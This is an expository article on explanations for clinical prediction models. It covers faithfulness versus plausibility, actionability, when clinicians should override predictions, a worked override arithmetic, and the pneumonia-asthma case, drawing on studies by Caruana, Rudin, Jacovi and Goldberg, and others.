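# Faithful and actionable explanations for clinical machine learning, and when clinicians should override a prediction

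## Predictions, explanations and overrides in clinical care

A clinical prediction model is software that turns a patient's data into a risk, a diagnosis or a recommendation. It is one form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient. Hospitals use these models to spot patients who are getting worse, read scans and choose treatments, and they expect clinicians to override the output when it is wrong. Many models also show an explanation, which is anything on the screen that gives a reason for the prediction. An explanation can help a clinician catch errors if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computed, and actionable, meaning that it bears on something the clinician can do for the patient. An explanation can have either property without the other.

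Suppose a doctor covering a general ward at night gets a phone alert that a 78-year-old patient's deterioration score has just passed 65 on a scale of 0 to 100. The chart lists a low oxygen level, a fast breathing rate and the patient's age as the main factors that raised the score. The doctor knows that this patient has chronic lung disease and usually has low oxygen levels. The doctor can go to the bedside, order tests and call for help, or decide that the alert is mistaken and carry on with the other patients.

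The patient is invented, but hundreds of hospitals use a score of this type, the Epic Deterioration Index, made by the health-records company Epic Systems. Doctors at Houston Methodist can open a summary page that shows the score with its contributing factors, according to the hospital system's *Epic Deterioration Index Module (EDI) for Providers* (2021). *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stanford Hospital used the index. The software recalculated the score every 15 minutes from 31 clinical measures. At 65 it alerted the patient's nurse and doctor, who were to meet briefly, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action, though the hospital required no specific step. In Stanford's validation, about one in five patients flagged at that cutoff went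 on to deteriorate (a precision of 20%). A doctor who dismisses such an alert will therefore usually be right, but will occasionally miss a patient who is about to arrest.

### Scores, thresholds and recommendations

A model's raw output is usually a number that is easy to misread. A score of 65 on Epic's index does not mean a 65% chance of deterioration, as the 20% precision shows. Somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alert, and that choice partly depends on how much interruption staff will tolerate. When St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto built its ward system, CHARTwatch, clinicians recommended a ratio of two false alerts to each true one. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team set the "high risk" threshold with that ratio in mind. In live use, about 27% of alerted patients met the outcome the team had tuned the threshold for, which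 is closer to three false alerts for each true one.

Some systems attach a required response to each level of the score. Two Brisbane hospitals use a warning score that runs from 0 to 8 and above, with mandated responses that range from more frequent observations to an immediate call to the emergency team. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed 15 nurses and doctors there. The doctors tended to want the probability of a specific event, while the nurses wanted to know how to respond. Outputs also reach staff in different ways. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists pop-up alerts, passive displays, ranked worklists, linked sets of orders and messages to a team, with pop-ups the most common form of alert in practice.

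It matters which of these outputs a clinician overrides, because an alert or a diagnosis can be plainly wrong, whereas a predicted risk of 20% is not refuted when the patient stays well. It therefore makes most sense to speak of overriding "wrong outputs" once a threshold has turned the risk into a yes or a no.

### Types of explanation

The list of contributing factors beside a ward score is an example of feature attribution, which gives each input a signed share of the prediction. For the patient above, the list might be: oxygen level +14, breathing rate +9, age +5, normal blood pressure −4. Methods such as SHAP and LIME produce such lists for models too complicated to read directly. The counterpart for images is a heat map (or saliency map), a coloured overlay that marks the regions said to have driven the prediction, such as a patch of retina or a shadow on a lung.

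Other explanations work by comparison. The software can find earlier patients with similar data and show what happened to them. A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change in the inputs that would change the output. For example, if the breathing rate had been 22 instead of 28, the score would have stayed under 65. A junior doctor in Brisbane asked Blythe and colleagues for something close to this, a way to adjust the one reading that was of no concern and see what the score became without it. With a counterfactual method, though, the software chooses the change, and may well choose one that the doctor has no interest in.

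An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation because its formula is simple enough to serve as one. For example, emergency doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford Score for patients with bleeding in the gut. It adds up points for blood tests, blood pressure, pulse and a few yes-or-no items such as fainting, to a maximum of 23, so anyone can see where a patient's points came from. Guidelines advise that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

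Written reasons are explanations in ordinary language, usually produced by a language model. Often the language model has no part in the prediction and only turns a table of feature attributions into prose, as in the systems that *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) studied. These explanations can fail if the attributions misrepresent the prediction model or if the prose misrepresents the attributions.

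### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard distinction between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The paper is about language-processing software, but the definitions are not specific to it.

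An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. If a text generator is trained on explanations that people wrote and then used to explain another model's decisions, it will produce the sort of reasons people give, but nothing guarantees that those reasons played any part in the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the stakes are high. Their example is a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and assumes that the accompanying reasons produced it. A doctor who reads "rising lactate suggests early sepsis" beside an alert is in much the same position.

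They also describe an invented system in which a false explanation is useful. When the system's answer is correct, it highlights random content words in a text, and when its answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. People who use it will do better because they learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights never reflect how the model reached its answer. So an improvement in users' decisions does not show that an explanation is faithful. A hospital might find such a signal useful as a warning, but a clinician who takes the highlights as the model's reasons, and bases further reasoning on them, would be misled.

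Expert approval of an explanation does not establish that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was true of it would not need the explanation. A heat map that matches a radiologist's own markings is plausible, but the model may not have used those pixels. Comparing an explanation with a correct answer has a similar flaw, since the explanation of a wrong prediction should show how the model went wrong.

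Researchers have tested faithfulness against the model's behaviour, and Jacovi and Goldberg found that these tests rest on three assumptions. The first is that models which make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it gives similar outputs, so the explanations should also be similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, so erasing the parts an explanation ranks highest should change the output. All three are open to dispute. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the third, which earlier critics had attacked with some justification.

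They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it will always differ from the model on some input. Users need to know whether it is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. In a hospital, those regions can be recognisable groups of patients. Kamalov took a model that predicts the onset of Alzheimer's disease, hid the results of costly tests from it and computed feature attributions. Between 12% and 23% of the total credit went to the hidden tests, because the software fills in a substitute value for each missing result and the attribution method treats that value as evidence. A list of feature attributions could therefore be sound for a patient with complete records but misleading for one who declined a lumbar puncture.

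Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the label "inherently interpretable" is also a claim that somebody has to verify. They cite attention mechanisms, components of neural networks that researchers considered self-explanatory until later work cast doubt on this. Verifying the claim is trivial for a 23-point bleeding score, but may not be for a much larger model.

### Actionability

An explanation is actionable to the degree that it helps a clinician choose what to do next for this patient, including whether to override the prediction. Much of the literature instead applies the word to models and predictions, and its definitions are useful because they set a demanding standard. *From explainability to clinical actionability* asks developers to name the decision that may change. For a patient with a thyroid nodule, the decision to biopsy depends on whether a well-calibrated risk crosses the biopsy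 threshold, which the classifier's overall accuracy does not determine. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* adds that the prediction should lead to a definable action that staff can carry out soon and had not already considered or prioritized.

Ward alerts can fail that last condition even when they are accurate. *Implementation of Passive Deterioration Index Alerts in an Intermediate Care Unit* reports a pilot in which coloured icons marked patients with high scores. Both before and after the hospital introduced the icons, clinicians typically acted about six to eight hours before a patient's score was high enough to trigger one, and outcomes did not measurably change. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of those alerts would have given staff the reasons for a problem they were already treating. Results were better at Stanford, where Gallo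 and colleagues estimated that emergency calls, intensive care transfers and cardiac arrests fell by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1) for patients near the alert threshold. They tested the score, the alert and the nurse–doctor meeting together, so the separate effects of the score and of any list of factors shown beside it are unknown.

Ehrmann, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Making machine learning matter to clinicians*, proposed putting a number on actionability. They define it as a model's ability to improve medical decisions compared with the clinician's judgement alone, and they measure it by how far the model reduces uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, from information theory. If a clinician gives each possible diagnosis a probability p, the entropy is

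H = −Σ p log p,

which is zero when one diagnosis is certain and largest when all are equally likely. The actionability of the model at the diagnosis stage is the clinician's entropy minus the model's, averaged over a set of test patients.

In an invented example, a clinician considers four causes of a fever equally likely, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. A model that puts 70% on infection and 10% on each of the other three causes has an entropy of about 1.36 bits, a reduction of 0.64 bits. For treatment, Ehrmann and colleagues apply the same subtraction to what may happen to the patient next. They weight the possible results of each treatment by how likely the clinician is to choose it, do the same for the treatments the model recommends, and compare the entropies of the two forecasts.

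The measure is weak because it does not account for whether the model's predictions are correct. Ehrmann and colleagues concede that a model that greatly reduces entropy may be "confidently wrong", and that a model that always gives one diagnosis a probability of 100% would look very actionable. A shorter list of diagnoses may also leave the plan unchanged, while a screening model can be valuable because it raises doubt about a patient everyone thought was fine. Ehrmann and colleagues therefore offer the measure as an early filter for models under development. For later stages they prefer net benefit, which weighs the good done by acting on true positives against the harm of acting on false positives, across a range of risk thresholds.

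Explanations could be tested the same way, by comparing a clinician's list of diagnoses after seeing the prediction alone with the list after also seeing the explanation. This test would have the same weakness in a worse form, since a persuasive falsehood narrows the list just as well as a true reason does. It seems safer to measure what the clinician did differently. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a trial protocol, takes roughly this approach for alerts and plans to measure the time to specific steps such as stronger antibiotics or a critical care consultation. Kamalov suggests that the most useful sentence in an explanation is often the one about which test to order next, and an explanation of that kind at least names an action.

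### Grounds for an override

An override is a clinician's decision to depart from the model's output, whether by dismissing an alert or by calling the emergency team for a patient whose score is low. Senior nurses in Brisbane told Blythe and colleagues about staff who suspected that a patient was deteriorating but held back because the score had not reached the threshold. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Adherence is the share of cases in which the clinician's final decision matches the output. Whether high adherence is good depends on how often the output is right, so researchers aim for appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes this as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act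 accordingly.

The most familiar reason to override a prediction is that the clinician knows something missing from the model's data. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the Glasgow-Blatchford Score has no item for them, and a doctor may learn of them only by asking the patient. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) tested whether such knowledge affects doctors' decisions. From 3,617 emergency patients with gut bleeding, they formed 1,000 pairs in which both patients had identical values on all nine inputs to the score. In 44 pairs, the doctors had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two went on to have a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. They were evidently using information that no model could extract from the nine inputs.

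Yet relying on the score would arguably have led to better decisions overall. Admitting everyone with more than 2 points would have been correct for 66% of patients and caught 97% of those with bad outcomes, while the doctors were correct for 55% and caught 99%. Clinicians can have real knowledge that the score lacks and still make worse decisions on average, so "the clinician knew more" is a weaker defence of overriding than it sounds. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) concludes that hospitals should ask whether human judgement improves on the best algorithm they can feasibly run, not which of the two performs better on average.

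An explanation helps only indirectly when the model lacks relevant information, because the doctor has to notice what the explanation leaves out. If it lists only the top five factors, the doctor cannot tell whether a missing factor was unavailable to the model or was given little weight. A full list of inputs would be better than a ranking for this purpose.

A second ground for overriding a prediction is that its inputs are wrong, and a list of the features behind the prediction can help clinicians notice this. The records behind CHARTwatch contained a body temperature of 6,932 °C and a breathing rate of 20,147 per minute. Software can easily catch errors that large. Clinicians in Brisbane complained about a subtler kind, a single mistaken breathing rate that is high enough to trigger an alert but low enough to be believed. If the explanation lists "breathing rate: 38" first, a nurse can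 count again at the bedside. Automatic cleaning can hide errors, however. A rule that caps extreme values at the 99th percentile would turn 6,932 °C into 38.3 °C, an ordinary fever, and the screen would need to display the original reading for anyone to spot the mistake. Some developers filter the inputs before the model uses them. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a ward model that predicts intensive care transfer or death within 24 hours. According to the model registry of CHAI, a health AI coalition, eCARTv5 uses only vital signs that a registered nurse has confirmed. Data can also be late, and *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* notes that clinicians often see subtle signs of decline before the warning scores register them.

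The patient may also be unlike the patients in the training data. The CHARTwatch team developed its model on admissions from 2011 to 2019 and then had to decide whether to use it for people with COVID-19, which none of those patients had. Most explanations of a single prediction don't show this kind of mismatch. A feature list, for example, looks much the same for a typical patient and an unprecedented one. Showing similar past cases could reveal the problem, provided the screen also shows how different the nearest case is from the patient. The clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* asked for something simpler, a description of the training population to compare with their own patient.

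The remaining ground for an override is that the model relies on a bad cue. *MultiRetNet*, which presents a model for diabetic eye disease, describes a hypothetical clinician who rejects a grade because the heat map highlights a badly aligned part of the scan. The clinician records a reason code such as "off-target localisation" and enters a different grade. Clinicians can discover missing knowledge, a faulty reading or an unusual patient without an explanation, but they are unlikely to detect a bad cue in a single prediction without one. Unfaithful explanations also do the most damage here, because a heat map that misrepresents the model can lead the clinician to reject a sound prediction for a fault it never had. Even a faithful heat map on the wrong region shows only that the model relied on poor evidence, and the grade may still be correct.

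Clinicians also override outputs that they accept as accurate, because they think the threshold is wrong for this patient or prefer a different treatment. *Operationalizing clinical artificial intelligence through secure FHIR pipelines* therefore warns that override rates alone cannot identify error. Counting overrides also takes care. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports that, in a trial where review after an alert was optional, clinicians reassessed or treated 48.4% of 2,906 flagged patients within a day. For the rest, clinicians may have deliberately overridden the alert, not read it, or already started treatment.

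### The arithmetic of overriding

Whether overriding helps depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on how well clinicians spot its errors. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong. Clinicians correct a share h of the wrong outputs (correct overrides) and spoil a share f of the right ones (harmful overrides). The net gain per case, compared with following the model every time, is

e × h − (1 − e) × f.

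The table applies this to 1,000 cases, using invented values of h = 70% and f = 10%. At these values the clinicians do well, catching most errors and leaving nine out of ten correct outputs alone.

| Model accuracy | Wrong outputs | Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 140 | 80 | +60 | 860 |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 90 | −20 | 880 |
| 95% | 50 | 35 | 95 | −60 | 890 |

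Overrides by equally skilled clinicians improve decisions when the model is 80% accurate but worsen them when it is 95% accurate. Overrides break even when the error rate e equals f ÷ (h + f), which here is 12.5%, or a model accuracy of 87.5%. Patients still do best with the most accurate model, as the last column shows, but above 87.5% accuracy they would do even better if clinicians never overrode it.

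With a model that is 95% accurate, each percentage point by which an explanation lowers f saves 9.5 cases per 1,000, while each point by which it raises h saves 0.5. To break even, the clinicians in the table would have to cut f from 10% to below 3.7%. An explanation that reassures them when the model is right is therefore far more useful than one that exposes a few extra errors, as long as it does not also reassure them when the model is wrong.

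In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the advice given to participants was right in 75% of trials. With the first of four interfaces, participants' overrides corrected an error in 10.9% of all trials and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 24.2%. With the fourth, the figures were 8.9% and 17.0%. The net loss shrank because participants overrode the advice less often, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

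The formula assumes that every override of a wrong output produces the right answer. This is always true for a yes-or-no decision, but not for a diagnosis with ten candidates. If only half of the overrides of wrong outputs in the 80% row reached the correct diagnosis, the gain of 60 would become a loss of 10. The table also holds h fixed as accuracy rises, which is probably optimistic, because the errors that remain in a very good model may be the hard ones.

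It also treats all errors as equally bad, which clinicians do not. The emergency doctors in Alur and colleagues' study admitted 86% of patients, though about 42% turned out to need it, evidently because they would much rather admit someone unnecessarily than send home someone who is bleeding. If correcting an error has benefit B and spoiling a correct output does harm C, the net gain becomes e × h × B − (1 − e) × f × C. In the 95% row, overriding becomes beneficial once B is more than about 2.7 times C.

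The trade-off is reversed for the doctor with the phone. At Stanford's 20% precision, 800 of every 1,000 alerts are false and 200 are true. With the same invented values of h and f, doctors would rightly dismiss 560 of the false alerts and wrongly dismiss 20 of the true ones. That is a large gain in the number of correct decisions, but the benefit disappears if missing one deteriorating patient does as much harm as 28 unnecessary trips to the bedside.

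## Why a faithful explanation can fail to guide care

In the mid-1990s a large research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of its methods learned simple rules from past records, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. The pattern was real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered these patients' risk.

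*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the episode, which has become the standard example of a faithful explanation that could misguide care. An explanation that read "asthma lowers this patient's risk" would have described the model correctly, but a doctor who acted on it might have sent home someone who needed intensive care.

### The pneumonia model

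The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted inputs. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived, so 0.5 is guessing.) The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew several ways to correct how a neural network handled asthma, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had spotted. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network that had learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk would have recommended sending them home. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too, but the team could see the negative weight and change it.

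Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer type of model to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project, of whom 10.86% had died. The model computes a risk score by adding up a separate curve for each of 46 inputs and terms for ten pairs of inputs. A reader can inspect every curve. On held-out patients, the model reached an AUC of 0.858, slightly ahead of two methods that are much harder to read, random forests (0.846) and LogitBoost (0.849).

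The new model also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues propose either deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had missed. The researchers suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get care earlier, and recommend investigating before editing those terms.

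### A worked example

The arithmetic is easy to follow in an invented model with three inputs. Additive risk models usually work in log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), because contributions on that scale can simply be added. Each input's share of the prediction is its weight times its distance from the average patient:

share = weight × (patient's value − average value).

The baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Asthma has a weight of −0.5, and 10% of patients have it, so its average value is 0.1. Asthma therefore contributes −0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.45 for a patient who has it and −0.5 × (0 − 0.1) = +0.05 for a patient who doesn't.

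| | Patient with asthma | Same patient without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Breathing rate | +0.80 | +0.80 |
| Asthma | −0.45 | +0.05 |
| Total | −1.10 | −0.60 |
| Predicted risk of death | 25% | 35% |

Each column is a completely faithful explanation, because its numbers are the ones the model adds up. If the hospital sends patients with a predicted risk of 30% or more to intensive care, the patient without asthma goes there, and the otherwise identical patient with asthma goes to an ordinary ward.

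The 25% is a reasonable forecast of the risk when hospitals treat asthmatic patients as they always have, but the doctor choosing a ward needs to know the risk without that treatment. If asthma raised the log-odds by 0.5 under ordinary ward care, its share would be +0.45, the total −0.20 and the risk 45%. Deleting the asthma term gives a total of −0.65, or a 34% risk, which would get this patient into intensive care but still understate the danger. Redrawing the term could correct the estimate fully, but an expert would have to guess the new weight because the records contain few asthmatic patients who had ordinary care.

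A doctor who sees "asthma −0.45" and knows that intensive care lowered these patients' risk has a sound reason to override the prediction. Finding the minus sign odd is a weaker reason, because odd signs can be right. Caruana and colleagues also built a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. In it, 100 to 200 outpatient visits in the past year lower the predicted risk, although so many visits suggest serious illness. Many of these patients come in once or twice a week for dialysis, and regular care helps keep them from being readmitted. Their dialysis will continue whatever the model predicts, so the prediction remains accurate. The asthma prediction would become inaccurate because hospitals would use it to decide who gets intensive care. A list of feature attributions does not show this difference.

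A feature attribution shows the doctor how an input moved the prediction. Unless the model itself is causal, the attribution does not show what would happen to the patient if that input changed. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) makes this point, although it otherwise strongly supports explanations. Readable models may even encourage doctors to mistake a predictive explanation for a causal one. Caruana and colleagues admit that it is tempting to interpret their curves causally, and warn that adding or removing one input and retraining would change some of the other curves.

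### Other ways a faithful explanation can mislead

The inputs that contribute most to a prediction are often ones nobody can change. One patient in the readmission study had a predicted risk of 93%. The top four reasons were all counts of earlier stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in six months and 4 in three months. Together they added 1.11 to the log-odds, which triples the odds of readmission, but none of them suggests a treatment. The fifth and sixth reasons were large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug, from which Caruana and colleagues infer a stubborn infection and probable heart disease. A doctor could act on these two reasons, but a screen that showed only the top four would have left them out.

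Other inputs record what clinicians did. In the pneumonia data, blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, is entered as zero if nobody measured it or staff assumed it was normal. The model predicts a lower risk for patients with a zero, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. A doctor who takes "urea nitrogen: lowers risk" as reassurance about the kidneys is mistaking a colleague's first impression for a test result. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites a similar case in which a neural network for chest X-rays used the word "portable" printed on the image. Staff generally use portable machines for patients who are too ill to go to the radiology department. A heat map centred on that word would faithfully show what the network used, but it wouldn't help a doctor decide what is wrong with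 the lungs.

A shortened list of reasons can give a false picture even when every reason on it is true. The pneumonia model lowers the score of anyone under 50 by about 0.27. A separate term for age and cancer together adds most to the risk of the youngest cancer patients, perhaps because of cancers that began in childhood. If the display leaves out such paired terms, age will seem to lower the risk of a 20-year-old with cancer. Showing only the reasons that raise the risk causes a similar problem. For one patient in the readmission study, Caruana and colleagues list six such reasons, including two cancers, yet the predicted risk was 8.7%, just below the average of 8.9%, because terms missing from the list lowered it.

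Rewording an explanation can also mislead doctors. A language model that turns "asthma −0.45" into a sentence might write that the patient's asthma is well controlled, or leave asthma out because the minus sign looks like a mistake. Either version would read better to a doctor than the raw number, but would hide the only visible clue that something is wrong. A more defensible form of the same mistake is to present a doctor's inference as the model's reason. In the readmission example, the model had only linked high doses of the antibiotic with readmission, and the stubborn infection was a doctor's inference.

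When inputs are correlated, it is unclear what a faithful attribution should be. Suppose a model uses breathing rate and ignores oxygen level, but fast breathing and low oxygen usually occur together, with a correlation of 0.75. A patient is equally abnormal on both, and breathing rate adds 0.80 to the score. An attribution that is "true to the model" gives 0.80 to breathing rate and nothing to oxygen. One that is "true to the data" credits each input with the information it carries about the score. Someone who knew only the oxygen level would expect breathing rate to add 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60 to the score, while someone who already knew the breathing rate would learn nothing more about the score from the oxygen level. Shapley values, which SHAP is based on, average 0.60 and 0, so oxygen gets 0.30 and breathing rate gets the remaining 0.50.

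If the oxygen probe has slipped off the patient's finger, correcting the reading will not change this model's output, so a nurse using the second list may waste time on it. Attributions that are true to the data may suit a researcher studying the disease, but a clinician deciding whether to override a prediction needs to know which inputs the model used. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice. A model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history may never use race, but race is correlated with both. A second model built to imitate it could therefore reproduce its predictions with the rule that people will be arrested "because they are black". Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this error when it fitted a model that included race to COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race.

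A counterfactual explanation can describe a change that would flip the model's output without helping the patient. For the patient without asthma in the table, it could accurately state that a history of asthma would have brought the score below the threshold for intensive care, but nobody would act on that. An explanation is more dangerous when it names an input that doctors can change. The score would also fall below the threshold if the breathing-rate share dropped from 0.80 to 0.55, and an opioid could slow the patient's breathing enough to cause that drop while making the pneumonia more likely to kill the patient.

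### Whether clinicians need explanations at all

Rudin recommends replacing models that need a separate explanation with inherently interpretable ones. Any separate explanation differs from the model for some patients, since one that always matched it would make the original model unnecessary. If the explanation is wrong for one patient in ten, the doctor does not know which one. An interpretable model avoids this problem and lets users see which factors it leaves out. COMPAS, a proprietary score that courts use to predict reoffending, ignores the seriousness of the current crime. Judges have to combine that with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know the score omits it.

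Rudin rejects the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful inputs. She conjectures that a finite dataset usually allows many different models that perform almost equally well, known as a Rashomon set, and that a large enough set probably includes a simple one. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences predict rearrest about as well on data from one Florida county. Using many factors also makes data-entry errors more likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

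The pneumonia results support Rudin's claim about accuracy, since the readable model performed better. However, the rule learner, logistic regression and the additive model all learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, even though they were interpretable. Interpretability made the pattern visible, but somebody still had to recognise it as dangerous.

Medical images are a harder case for Rudin. Grote (2023) observes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that deep neural networks produced the breakthroughs in image diagnosis, and that decision trees or regression are unlikely to replace them. Rudin can reply that the proposed rule would ban a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin also points to networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, and that perform about as well as the ordinary networks they came from.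 Grote favours such hybrids, partly in the hope that they will hold up better when a hospital's equipment or patients change, but concedes that new evidence could overturn this preference.

The philosopher Alex John London takes nearly the opposite view, which Grote calls reliabilism. Medicine often works without anyone knowing why; for example, doctors prescribed lithium for decades without understanding how it steadies mood. London argues that a hospital should judge a model as it judges a drug, preferably by a randomized trial. Once a trial has shown that patients benefit, in his view, it does not matter that nobody can interpret the model.

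Caruana and colleagues tested their model on patients from the same dataset as the training patients, so the asthmatics among them had presumably received the same intensive care. In this kind of validation, the asthma pattern makes a model look better, and repairing it would probably reduce accuracy slightly. In a set of lecture slides, Caruana (2017) imagines a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, and says that it is still unsafe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

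London can answer that this supports running trials that measure what happens to patients, which reliabilists require. A trial in which the pneumonia model's predictions determined who went home might well have exposed the problem. But it would have done so by harming asthmatic patients, and if there were few of them, the overall result could still have looked good. Cinà and colleagues make the more practical point that developers can read a model and discard it if it is implausible before anyone runs a trial. They see no need to choose between explanation and thorough testing.

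Grote adds that a model's accuracy is less likely than a drug's effect to carry over to a new setting. A system for diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists in training could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting there was poor. This is a reason not to rely on a single trial, but it gives little support to the case for explanations, since testing at each hospital would catch the problem and a heat map would not fix it. Grote also objects that reliabilism leaves clinicians with little to do except defer, which is a more serious problem for anyone who expects them to override predictions. London's best reply is that deferring to a very accurate model may be better for patients, and the arithmetic of overriding partly supports this reply.

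In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods of explaining single predictions are unlikely to deliver the promised trust, transparency and protection against bias when a clinician is deciding about an individual patient. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, explanations can help people examine how a model behaves in general, but a user who sees an explanation for a single case often cannot tell whether it is sensible and relies on unwarranted intuition instead.

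Cinà and colleagues reply that this problem applies mostly to images. A single pixel means nothing, so when a heat map marks a kidney, nobody knows whether the software detected the kidney or something else in the same place. But in health records, "glucose" and "body mass index" have clear meanings that a doctor can weigh against other findings. This is only partly right, because 91% of patients in the pneumonia data had a recorded heart rate of zero, which meant that it was normal or had not been measured. Knowing what "asthma" means also doesn't explain why its sign is negative.

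The way the asthma rule was found also supports Ghassemi and colleagues. Researchers caught it by reading a whole model before anyone used it. A ward doctor at night has one patient's list, no access to the training data and little time. Cinà and colleagues hope that such doctors can still report suspicious explanations, so that developers can look for a wider fault. That seems more realistic than expecting doctors to diagnose the fault themselves.

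*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation, faithful or not, improves a single decision only to the extent that it lets the user check the answer. The paper's main example is a maze. If software draws a path to the exit, a person can trace it in seconds without knowing how the software found it. Feature lists rarely allow such a check. A model can reach a wrong answer for credible reasons or a right answer for bad ones, so judging the reasons does not settle whether the answer is correct.

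To support the claim, Fok and Weld collected 29 results from published experiments and recorded whether people working with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. They did better in all five results where the explanation let people check the AI's advice, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the advice and a confidence score were enough without an explanation. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, and they did so after the results were public. Only one of the 29 tasks was clinical, on sepsis treatment, and its explanations did not allow checking.

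Nobody can check a 25% risk of death at the bedside, so the pneumonia explanation fails by this standard, however faithful it is. A nurse can still recount the breathing rate, which is a useful partial check. Faithfulness matters for this check because if the list includes breathing rate when the model relied on something else, the nurse confirms a number that had no influence on the prediction.

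Fok and Weld also object to grading reliance by outcomes. Two patients can have identical data and predictions, yet one dies and the other lives, so the same decision to follow the model would be judged appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other. They would rather ask whether the clinician relied on the model or their own judgment according to which was more likely to be right, given what was known at the time. Experienced photographers do this when they switch off automatic exposure in snow, where they know it tends to fail. A doctor who knows that a pneumonia score is too low for asthmatic patients can likewise override it for all of them without studying the explanation each time. But somebody first had to learn about the asthma term from a faithful account of the model. Fok and Weld grant that faithful explanations may help users understand a system over time, and for clinicians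 who use the same score every night, that benefit could well outweigh any help with a single case.

### Designs that aim at both properties

Some developers try to build faithful explanations that clinicians can also check or use. Grote discusses a mammography network by Barnett and colleagues that compares the edge of a suspicious mass with stored examples and bases its prediction on the similarity. Radiologists had marked the edges in some of the training images, and training penalized the network for using irrelevant parts of an image. A radiologist can look at the same edge and disagree. But the network's AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote notes that nobody has yet shown that the design reduces diagnostic errors.

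*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) goes further and proves a link between the explanation and the decision. Its system, VERDICT, decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's entry criteria into logical conditions. It then looks up each condition in the patient's record and labels the value as observed, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. A solver, software that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, makes the decision. A second solver finds the smallest set of values that would have to change to reverse the decision, and VERDICT reports these as the pivotal conditions.

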